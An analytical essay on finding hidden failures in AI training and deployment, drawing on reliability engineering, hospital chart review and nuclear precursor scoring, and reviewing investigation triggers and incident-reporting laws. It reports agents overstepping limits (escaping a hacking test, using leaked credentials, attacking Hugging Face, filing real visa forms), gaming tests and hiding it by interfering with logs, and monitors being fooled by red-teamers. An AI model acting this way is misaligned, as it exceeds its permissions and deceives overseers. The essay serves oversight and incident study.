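In Anthropic's defence, Redwood accepts that the company's case for the safety of its models did not depend much on reading their reasoning, and so does not treat the errors as typical of its safety work. OpenAI later turned out to have made the same kind of mistake, although it calls monitorability an important part of its safety strategy. That makes it less likely that Anthropic was unusually careless, but it also supports Redwood's broader worry that AI companies do not yet have processes that reliably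 catch such errors before they reach several models.

Both companies have promised changes. OpenAI (2026) said it was improving its real-time detection of such grading, its safeguards against it, its stress tests of monitorability and its internal checks. But at Anthropic the problem continued into the next generation of models. The brokerage Webull reports that Anthropic later estimated that at least 2.7% of episodes were affected in the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of that training may have happened before Anthropic found the April error, in which case the figure is weak evidence of whether the company learned from it.

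Anthropic's new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1%. That limit is far less than 8%, but still ten times the share affected by the first error in Opus 4.6. Redwood thought even that error might have influenced the model's behaviour, because it came near the end of training. A limit on the overall share does not distinguish between an exposed spreadsheet task early in training and an exposed conversation about misuse near the end.

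## How do other fields find failures that give no sign?

Anthropic can keep accidental grading below its new limit only by looking for it, because no customer will report it. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear regulators and data centre operators all have failures like this. They routinely search for them, and some have measured how much they would miss if they waited for something to break.

### Hidden functions in aircraft

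The US Department of Defense sponsored *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a book by two United Airlines maintenance specialists on how to decide what maintenance an aircraft needs. The book calls a function hidden if the crew would not notice its failure during their normal duties. A fire detector operates whenever the engine is running, but if it stops sensing heat, the crew see no difference until there is a fire. A fire extinguisher is normally unused, so the crew learn whether it works only when they need it.

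In a 1975 study of a fleet of Boeing 747s, crews made about two thirds of the failure reports that came in while the aircraft were away from their maintenance base. The remaining reports included faults that a crew would not normally notice.

A hidden failure does harm only when another failure follows, as when an engine catches fire after its fire detector has stopped working. Nowlan and Heap require scheduled maintenance for anything with a hidden function, though they let many other parts run until they fail, since the crew will report the fault and a mechanic can fix it. If mechanics have no good way to prevent a hidden failure, they carry out a failure-finding task, which is an inspection for failures that have already happened. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International compares this to the surveillance tests at US nuclear plants, where staff run standby equipment to check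 that it still works.

A good test covers the whole chain from sensor to alarm. Efficient Plant's *Failure Finding*, an article for maintenance staff, recommends blowing smoke at a smoke detector and checking that the alarm sounds. It estimates that up to 40% of the ways a modern industrial system can fail are hidden.

Many AI safeguards have hidden functions in this sense. A monitor that reads transcripts for sabotage raises no alerts when there is no sabotage or when it is broken. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier was such a failure. The aviation method works almost unchanged for safeguards, because staff can insert a transcript that contains known sabotage and see whether an alert reaches the person on duty. A model's disposition is harder to test this way, since nobody knows which situation would bring it out.

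### How often to test, and how well

Suppose a safeguard fails at a constant rate λ, and staff test it at intervals of τ and repair any fault they find. At a time t after a test, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The probability therefore climbs from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, and its average is

λτ/2

Engineers call this the mean unavailability. It is the share of the time for which the safeguard is broken without anyone knowing.

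Nowlan and Heap give the example of an item that fails 0.5 times per 1,000 hours and is inspected every 500 hours. It has a 78% chance of surviving from one inspection to the next, so they estimate its average availability at 89%, halfway between 100% and 78%. The formula gives an unavailability of 12.5% instead of their 11%, because it is an approximation that slightly overstates unavailability when λτ is 0.25. They mention 95% availability as a common target when safety is not at stake. To reach it, mechanics would have to inspect this item about every 200 hours.

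Nowlan and Heap write that failure-finding tasks are "always effective if the inspection interval is short enough." That is true only if the test can find every fault. Let c be its coverage, the share of faults it can find. The other faults accumulate until the safeguard goes out of service after a time T, so the mean unavailability becomes

cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

The first row of the table is for a safeguard that fails at a rate of 0.1 a year and stays in service for three years. Staff test it every three months with a test that can find 80% of faults. The safeguard is broken without their knowledge 4% of the time, and faults the test cannot find account for three quarters of that time.

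| Testing | From faults the test can find | From faults it cannot find | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months, 80% coverage | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Every month, 80% coverage | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| Every three months, 90% coverage | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.026 |

Testing three times as often helps less than raising the coverage from 80% to 90%. Even continuous testing would leave the 3% untouched.

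The same reasoning applies to AI models, but the numbers would be less trustworthy. Coverage is hard to know because a model may behave better when it detects a test, whereas a smoke detector responds to test smoke as it would to a real fire. The service life can also be longer than it looks. If a fault passes from one model to the next, as OpenAI's goblins did, T is the life of the whole series. Doubling T in the first row would raise the total from 0.04 to 0.07.

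The assumption of a constant failure rate fits models worst. A pump can break on any day, but a model's weights stay the same between updates, so a disposition that comes from training is there from the first day of use. A test that misses it then will probably miss it again three months later. The danger changes mostly when something else changes, such as the model's tools, instructions or tasks. Developers would therefore gain more from new tests, and from testing after each such change, than from repeating an old test on a fixed schedule.

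### Silent errors in data centres

Computers can fail silently too. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) says that most system software relies on the assumption that a processor stops when it fails. But a defective chip may keep running and miscalculate. If the program then finishes normally and reports no error, engineers call the result silent data corruption.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 in every million chips pass the manufacturer's tests but turn out to be defective during their lifetimes, while the industry expects 500 at most. About 1,000 in every million can corrupt data silently. When Google's engineers tested processors known to be defective, the median rate was one wrong output for roughly every 1,200 hours of testing.

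Mitra and colleagues also recorded how Google found the defective machines on one widely used type of server:

- A few days of testing after installation, before the machines did any work, found 12%.
- Further tests, run in idle moments or while machines were out of use, found 29%.
- Following up suspicious events and known warning signs found 49%.
- Checks built into important services found the last 10%.

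Each method could find only the defective machines that earlier methods had missed. Some of the chips probably became defective only after Google's first test, so the 12% understates how well that test found existing faults. But the percentages also leave out defective machines that nobody has found.

These figures are for hardware, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages for AI models. But Google found most of the bad machines only after putting them to work, even though a calculation has a right answer to check against. An AI developer that relies mainly on tests before release should expect to miss some failures, particularly since it often has no right answer to compare with.

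Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for detailed analysis, choosing those that seem worth the effort. In 36% of these cases, the manufacturer could not reproduce any fault. One reason is that manufacturers often cannot run Google's full workload, so they test the chip under different conditions from those in which it failed. A test can therefore miss a fault even though the chip cannot detect that it is being tested. A similar mismatch between test conditions and actual use probably explains why OpenAI underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

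Meta (2025) tests its entire fleet of servers every 45 to 60 days. A detectable fault that is equally likely to begin at any point between tests will go unnoticed for half the interval on average, or about three to four weeks. An engineer who suspects a chip can also run the same calculation on another one, and then replace the bad chip. Comparing or swapping copies of a model doesn't work for a disposition, because every copy has the same weights.

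Security teams also look for silent failures through threat hunting, which means searching logs for signs of intruders who have set off no alarm. Unlike a faulty chip, an intruder can change methods to avoid being found, so threat hunting is the closer precedent for a model that behaves differently under test. At OpenAI, a routine check for new administrator accounts might have exposed the agents' control of the package server before the outage did.

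Software companies already have ways to look for failures that cause no outage. AI developers who borrow only the postmortem leave these out, because a postmortem starts from a visible event.

### Reading hospital charts

A hospital patient's chart may contain evidence of harm that nobody has reported. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the Global Trigger Tool in 2003 to find such evidence without reading every page closely. Reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, look through a chart for triggers such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. When they find a trigger, they must investigate whether medical care injured the patient. A doctor then checks their conclusions.

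Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared this with two common alternatives, voluntary reporting by staff and a set of Patient Safety Indicators, which software calculates from the codes that hospitals assign when a patient leaves. They applied all three methods to the same random sample of 795 adult patients who had stayed more than a day at one of three large US hospitals in October 2004.

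Together, the methods found 393 adverse events. At one hospital, a separate team also reviewed the sampled patients' complete records, so the researchers could estimate each method's sensitivity, the share of harmed patients it identified.

| Method | Adverse events found | Share of the total | Sensitivity at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 90% | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 9% | 5.8% |
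| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% | 0% |

About a third of admissions involved at least one adverse event. The researchers had chosen these hospitals for their well-established safety programmes, including reporting systems, yet staff had reported only four of the events and none of the eight in which the patient died. The indicators picked up four of those eight, so a cheap automated search was worth having even though it missed most of the harm.

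The results probably make the trigger tool look somewhat better than it is. The institute that developed it paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute. They also used a broad definition of harm. More than half of the events were in the mildest category, temporary harm that needed some treatment, and the researchers did not assess whether the events were preventable. But the gap between 354 and 4 is far too large for these factors to explain all of it.

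For AI developers, the most important result is that voluntary reports performed poorly. A blameless culture encourages people to report what they know, but it cannot produce reports about something nobody has recognised. Classen and colleagues did not find out how many reports were missing because of reluctance rather than ignorance, so better morale might have helped somewhat.

The same method suits transcripts. Anthropic's scans for hacking incidents resembled it, with web addresses among the triggers. Other triggers might be a model deleting a log, or trying again after the system has refused it permission. The method is weaker here because a model writes much of its own transcript, whereas nurses, doctors and laboratories write a patient's chart. Mythos 5 explained away its attack as part of a simulation, and one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have accepted the explanation. It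 is therefore safer to base triggers on what a model did than on the reasons it gave.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Classen and colleagues needed a sample of only 795 patients because harm occurred in a third of admissions. Serious misbehaviour by AI models is presumably much rarer, so a sample of transcripts may contain none.

If a share p of all runs contains some failure, the probability that none of n randomly chosen runs contains it is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If reviewers find nothing in n randomly chosen transcripts, they can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

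This assumes they would recognise every case. If they recognise only a share r, the limit rises to 3/(nr). For 10,000 transcripts and a detector that catches 30% of cases, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A service that handles a million runs a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily.

The formula is not much use without a measured value for r. In the hospital study, the Patient Safety Indicators identified 5.8% of harmed patients. At that detection rate, 10,000 clean records would still be consistent with a rate as high as about 0.5%. Voluntary reports identified none of the harmed patients, so an absence of reports at that hospital would not have ruled out any rate. A developer can estimate r by mixing known cases into the transcripts and counting how many the reviewers catch, though invented cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

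Random sampling is also a poor way to find very rare failures. Anthropic's July scan found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and they seem to have involved six runs. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have missed all six about 64% of the time. A quick search of every transcript, followed by a closer look at the suspicious ones, is more likely to find such failures, provided the quick search looks for the right signs.

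A sample of runs can't limit the failure rate under conditions it doesn't include. For example, a model might sabotage its work only when it finds convincing evidence that its developer is about to replace it. If no run so far has contained such evidence, every stored transcript could be clean even if the model would sabotage its work every time it found some. Developers can stage this condition and sample from those runs instead. With a perfect detector, 3,000 clean staged runs would put the sabotage rate below 0.1%, but only for runs like those. If the model can tell that the situation is staged, this limit is only weak evidence of what it would do in a real one.

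### Scoring a fault that did no harm

When a search finds a failure, someone has to decide how serious it was, and the absence of harm is a poor guide. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked on this problem since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which damaged a reactor core. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how NRC analysts score faults and near misses at nuclear plants.

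For a fault that caused no immediate trouble, such as a broken backup generator, analysts use a computer model of the plant to calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage. The calculation covers the exposure period, the entire time the equipment could not have done its job. An increase of at least one in a million makes the fault a precursor, and an increase of at least one in a thousand makes it a significant precursor, which the agency reports to Congress. If something has already gone wrong, such as a loss of the plant's outside power supply, the analysts instead calculate the probability that core damage would follow.

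The score depends on the exposure period, so a fault is rated more serious the longer it goes undetected. A fault that adds four in a million to the yearly probability of core damage reaches the threshold in about three months. When a generator fails its monthly test, the exposure period may go back to the last test it passed.

Analysts also check whether faults overlapped. In one NRC example, two pumps from different safety systems each turn out to have been broken for three months, with six weeks of overlap. Analysts score the six weeks when both were broken, then score the remaining time for each pump separately. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, they assessed a corroded reactor vessel head together with possible faults in the emergency cooling system that staff had discovered on other dates. They estimated that these problems raised the probability of core damage by 0.6 percentage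 points, six times the threshold for a significant precursor, although no accident had occurred.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports from plant operators. Analysts looked closely at 24 of these and counted nine as precursors. They added a tenth that was found through an inspection and had no event report. Eight of the ten were faults that had lasted between 92 days and a year.

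A fault can be a precursor even if nobody was to blame. After a generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC decided that the operator's performance had not been deficient. Its analysts still assessed the failure and found that it had raised the probability of core damage at one of the plant's two reactors by one in 100,000. This goes further than a blameless postmortem, which usually starts from somebody's error.

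Concentrating only on hidden faults would also miss much of the risk in the NRC's figures. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk, and both were losses of outside power, which no operator could have overlooked.

AI developers cannot copy the calculation, because they have nothing like the NRC's plant models. Nuclear engineers agree on what core damage is, know which systems prevent it and have decades of data on how often those systems fail. To score accidental grading this way, Anthropic would need the probability that a model had acquired dangerous goals, the probability that its reasoning would otherwise have revealed them, and the probability that every other safeguard would then have failed. Redwood's estimate of 3% for one such step at OpenAI was a personal judgement. Multiplying several such guesses would give a number that looked much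 more precise than it was.

The exposure period and the overlaps are worth recording even without a score. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue in June 2026, agents controlled the package server, nothing was monitoring their reasoning, and most ran an unusually persistent model. The staff might have decided differently if they had seen a list of all the concurrent problems and how long each had lasted.

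## What should trigger an investigation at an AI developer?

Someone has to decide to investigate a model before anyone can list its overlapping faults. Software operations teams make that decision in advance by setting triggers, but nearly all of Google's triggers depend on downtime, lost data or an engineer stepping in. OpenAI's on-call staff faced none of these when they let the hacking test continue in June 2026.

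A developer could add investigation triggers that don't depend on an outage. The table compares seven. Each would require staff to open an inquiry but not always to stop the model, so a false alarm may lead to anything from an hour's reading to an interrupted training run.

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a stated boundary, even harmlessly | Break-ins and failed attempts at them | Deception or sabotage within the model's permissions | Low if staff read the transcript, high if they stop the run |
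| Training breaks a written rule | Errors such as accidental chain-of-thought grading | Bad habits from training that followed every rule | Hours to check records, weeks to test a model for damage |
| A test gives an unexpected result | Changes from one model to the next | Whatever the tests do not cover or the model hides from them | A repeated test, perhaps a delayed release |
| A monitoring alert exceeds a set severity | Known kinds of misbehaviour, quickly | New kinds, and reasoning that misleads the monitor | Paused work, and staff who learn to dismiss alerts |
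| A member of staff reports something odd | Oddities that no rule anticipated | Whatever nobody reads or recognises | An hour or two |
| Another developer discloses a failure | Failures that several companies share | Failures that nobody has found or disclosed | A search of stored transcripts |
| A random review falls due | Common failures of any recognisable kind | Rare failures | None beyond the planned cost of the review |

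### Boundaries crossed without harm

At OpenAI, the boundary trigger would have applied first. On 8 May 2026 an agent in a training run needed files it could not reach and tried, unsuccessfully, to get onto the internet through the package server. On 13 May another agent, looking for a missing file, used a Hugging Face user's credentials that had leaked online. On 26 May agents used six such credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity with the July attack, but it was the same kind of behaviour towards the same company, almost seven weeks earlier.

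A trigger that counted failed attempts would have opened an inquiry 58 days before the 5 July outage alert, provided that transcripts were being checked for such attempts. OpenAI's monitoring at the time focused on coding agents that its own staff used.

Boundary crossings that cause no harm can also reveal a pattern found in more serious cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. The model had responded to a broken task by looking for a workaround on somebody else's system, as the agents that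 attacked Hugging Face had done, but an outage team would see little to investigate.

The trigger works best when software can check the boundary. Software can check a rule like "use only the credentials supplied with the task" more easily than "act responsibly", which needs a judgement each time. A developer that runs many agents on hard tasks will probably still record more boundary crossings than it can investigate fully, so it also needs a way to rank them.

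### Ranking cases in which nobody was hurt

METR has catalogued 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents defied their users, while others escaped from a test or fabricated their results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains how it places such incidents on two scales:

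- Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended, for example by getting round a safeguard or taking resources it was not meant to have.
- Deceptiveness covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions, such as lying to users or erasing evidence.

Neither scale depends on harm. The visa model would presumably score fairly high on overreach and low on deceptiveness, since Hoefer mentions no attempt to hide anything. An agent that quietly faked a test result while working only in its assigned files would score low on overreach and high on deceptiveness. The faked result may deserve attention sooner, because an agent that conceals its actions also damages the records that staff need to find other failures.

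The Hugging Face incident shows how much a developer can miss by ranking events only by damage to outsiders. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate hearing on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Agents found ways to cheat on the tests, then spent days trying to hide it, including by attempting to interfere with logs. Painter described the attack on Hugging Face as "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". If OpenAI had ranked these events only by damage to outsiders, the attempts to interfere with its logs would have come near the bottom.

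METR's scales also have gaps. The overreach scale uses the word "knowingly," which makes Mythos 5 hard to score. The model called its target simulated, and Anthropic could not determine what it believed. Investigators could instead base the score on the evidence available to the model when it acted.

The scales also rate an agent's conduct in a single incident, so they can underrate behaviour that spreads. On 12 May an agent at OpenAI left an open request for a missing file. That note would score close to zero on both scales, but it mattered because other agents copied the idea. A developer should therefore also record how often a behaviour recurs, whether it is spreading and how long it has gone on. Neither scale covers accidental chain-of-thought grading, because it is not something the model did.

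An agent's apparent purpose could give a case higher priority for investigation. METR found that agents routinely overreached or deceived to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. If an agent tried to keep access to a system for reasons unrelated to its task, that would be a new kind of event, and a developer should investigate it in depth even if the attempt was clumsy and failed.

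The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also ranks incidents. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. The shared level may help officials judge how worried to be, but a developer can't use it to decide which of the three to investigate first.

The catalogue's total of 44 does not measure how often such cases occur. METR drew its cases from companies' published documents, private reports from companies and cheating on its own tests, so a developer that searches hard and reports honestly will add more cases than one that does neither. Senator Andy Kim raised the concern at the hearing that policymakers do not know the full scale of the problem because many incidents may never become public. Painter argued in his written testimony (Painter, 2026) that policymakers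 need reliable facts about what people have actually observed AI systems do.

METR wants companies to track all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. This makes a low threshold practical, because most cases need only a short entry in a register. Developers could still use the register to notice when a minor behaviour starts to recur.

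### OpenAI's escalation protocol

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI announced a protocol in which alerts, staff observations and boundary crossings can all lead to escalation. Monitors examine models' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage and similar misbehaviour. When they find something concerning, OpenAI aims for the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes, but does not guarantee it.

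The most severe alerts, such as those for violating a critical security boundary, page the responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

The pause rule requires someone to make a case for letting a test run, instead of for stopping it, as was previously required. On 19 July, an alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Even if notification and checking had each taken a full 30 minutes, the new rule would have required a pause by 13:03, more than four and a half hours earlier.

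The alert of 27 June is a harder test of the rule, because it was accurate and the staff had an explanation for it. Responders could again decide within half an hour that the alert was false because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to attack things. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to count an alert as false only when the activity did not happen or was within the test's stated limits, whether or not staff could explain it.

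OpenAI's planned list of escalation triggers should help. It includes attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and circumvention of a third party's security controls. The responders on 27 June found agents exchanging messages through the package server. If unauthorised coordination had been a trigger then, they would have had to escalate that finding, whatever the test was for.

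In August OpenAI was still deciding which behaviours belong at each severity level and what each level requires. It planned separate thresholds for training runs, to determine whether staff must contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one. The protocol will also give named teams the authority to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, coordinate warnings to affected outsiders and approve a restart. The authority to approve a restart matters as much as the authority to stop. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests while the leaders of the response still did not know what the agents had been doing on the server.

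False alarms will limit how widely OpenAI can apply the pause rule. Suppose a company has a million agent runs a day and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert in one of every 100,000. Responders would get ten false alerts a day, each with a half-hour deadline. At one in 10,000, they would get a hundred and would probably start dismissing them out of habit. The severe category therefore has to be narrow. Someone still has to read the transcripts behind lesser alerts, but can do so more slowly.

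Monitors can also fail to raise an alert at all. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. In October 2026, two months after the protocol, METR's *Updates* reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment and found several new vulnerabilities.

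Models' reasoning may also become harder to read. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, in a way people could not fully understand. A monitor that depends on readable reasoning would be weakest with such a model, so a developer also needs triggers that work without readable reasoning.

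### Broken training rules and surprising tests

If a developer forbids graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, it can have any breach of that rule trigger an investigation and use software to check the training records for breaches. But the developer must first write the rule down, which Anthropic apparently had not done clearly when it trained Claude Opus 4.

Confirming a breach may take only hours, but testing whether it did damage may require repeating part of a model's training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Instant. The trigger should first prompt inexpensive checks, such as counting the affected episodes and seeing what they were about. The developer can then decide whether to pay for experiments. A rule about grading would not have helped with OpenAI's goblins, because they came from a reward that staff had introduced on purpose.

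An unexpected test result can reveal an error that nobody has found in the records. The sharp drop in how often Opus 4.6 mentioned its secret side task may have been such a result, but Anthropic accepted an explanation that applied just as well to the older model. A rule that unexpected results trigger an investigation would have helped only if it had required staff to test their explanation.

Staff also have to say what they expect before they see the result, because they can explain almost any result afterwards. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues made at OpenAI could serve this purpose. For example, calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was about 20 times as common as forecast. A company could commit to investigating whenever a measured rate is more than, say, three times the forecast.

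A developer that runs many tests will get some surprising results by chance. If it runs 200 independent tests on a new model and investigates every result that had at most a 5% probability of occurring by chance, it should expect ten false alarms even when nothing has changed. With a threshold of 0.1%, it would average one false alarm for every five models but miss more small changes. Repeating each surprising test on fresh questions would remove most of the false alarms and require little extra testing.

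### Reports from staff and from other companies

OpenAI's expert testers felt that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was slightly off, a safety researcher was the first to suspect the goblin problem, and a team saw agents reach the internet in May. Staff reports of observations like these would be a valuable trigger for investigations, as long as somebody has a duty to follow them up.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, the channel is for information about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law's disclosure rules. A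 researcher who has seen one agent leave a note for another does not have that kind of information, so employees need a channel with a much lower threshold for reporting such observations.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator. People are more willing to trust NASA with their reports because it does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity.

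Another company's disclosure can trigger an investigation. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic's July search, though by then the earliest incident was about three months old. This trigger also depends on another company finding a failure first and describing it in enough detail for others to know what to search for.

Anthropic has promised criteria for when it will publish what it learns about its models' behaviour. Clear criteria would make silence more informative. If a company commits to publishing every case of a certain kind and publishes none, others can at least infer that it has not recognised any.

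### Random reviews

A scheduled random review is the only one of the seven triggers that needs neither a suspicion nor a prior event. Reading 500 randomly chosen transcripts a week at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, roughly full-time work for two people. If one transcript in 100 contains a failure that reviewers would recognise, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one such transcript. If the failure occurs in one transcript in 10,000, the chance is only 5%.

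Random review is also a check on the other triggers. If a reviewer finds a boundary crossing that produced no alert, both the monitor and the model have failed, and the developer needs to investigate both. Google's list treats a monitoring failure as a reason to investigate too, but random review gives staff a regular chance to find one.

### What the law counts as an incident

The legal thresholds are much higher than any of these. Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into four stages: a hazard is a condition within the system, a situation exposes that hazard to the outside world, a near miss could have caused harm, and a harm event caused it. They count only near misses and harm events as incidents. A latent failure is a hazard, so a law about incidents may not cover it.

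SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists them as enacted:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

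A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments limited some of the categories to cases with actual harm. The theft of a leading model's weights therefore does not count if nobody has been hurt yet.

Only the deception clause covers failures without harm. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but the Hugging Face incident might still qualify because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. Painter testified that agents had tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they completed their tasks. This behavior would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it did. The definition doesn't cover accidental grading or, on Hoefer's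 account, the visa applications.

The clause also depends on a diagnosis, because a developer has to decide that its model was being deceptive. Anthropic took 41 days from its first account of the July incidents to conclude that its models had been misaligned. Under the text of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, however long the fault existed before discovery.

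New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, has the same four categories but a stricter deadline. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. This suits latent failures better, since a developer cannot postpone its deadline by leaving the facts unexamined. It's less clear whether the 72 hours would begin if only one research team knew the facts, which might have been decisive at OpenAI in May. DWT also advises companies to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time, and Anthropic's July diagnosis suggests how hard that may be.

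The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so it could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was injured. Draft European Commission guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, define incidents more broadly, by their "actual or potential negative consequences".

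| | Is harm necessary? | Are near misses covered? | Are internal models covered? | When does the clock start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In three of four categories | Only under the deception clause | Yes | On discovery of the incident |
| RAISE Act | In three of four categories | Only under the deception clause | Yes, if the developer offers models in New York | On determination or reasonable belief |
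| EU Code of Practice | Generally, though a serious security breach counts | Not as serious incidents | Doubtful for a model never released | On awareness that the model was involved |

Both state laws require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, even when there has been no incident. This gives a company a regular occasion to look for latent failures, but how thoroughly it looks depends on which assessments it chooses to make.

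Reports under these laws will do little to alert other developers. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, aggregated information, once a year from 2027. New York's annual reports begin in 2028 and go to the governor and legislative leaders. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. In New York, missing a report can cost a developer $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

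Hoefer reports that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October 2026, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, including during training.

A bill in Congress would go further by requiring the most advanced developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce (Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). A company would have to report a dangerous capability even if nobody had used it to cause harm, but it would still have to find the capability first.

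## Which investigation methods can trace a disposition to its causes?

A trigger determines when an investigation opens, but not how investigators should conduct it. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to check invoices against a supplier's database. One day the agent's login has expired, and the agent fills in the missing amounts with plausible numbers and reports that every invoice matches. Nobody notices until a reviewer happens to read the transcript 70 days later.

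An outage team would draw up a timeline and ask a chain of "why" questions. The report was wrong because the agent invented the amounts. It invented them because it could not open the database, which happened because nobody had renewed the login. The team would then set up automatic renewal, which is sensible, but the agent may well invent numbers again when another tool fails.

The team identified the expired login as the cause because logins appear in the records it consulted. Millions of training episodes may explain why the agent made up numbers instead of asking for help, but none of them is on the timeline. The agent's behavior in the transcript may also be partly due to chance. If staff repeated the task 100 times, the agent might make up numbers in eight runs and report the expired login in the other 92.

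The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only confused and was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter, and the developer would need something stronger and more expensive.

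### Investigators find what they look for

Safety researchers call what happened to the invoice team *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. In a 2009 paper of that name, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual relied on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, and they generally considered people, technology, organisation and information. The causes investigators found reflected these assumptions, and each cause then typically became a specific problem to fix.

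The study examined manuals, so it is better evidence of what investigators are told to look for than of how often they miss something. But the point applies fairly strongly to AI developers, whose review templates come from outages. A template with fields for the recent change, the failed alarm and the broken component has no field for a training reward.

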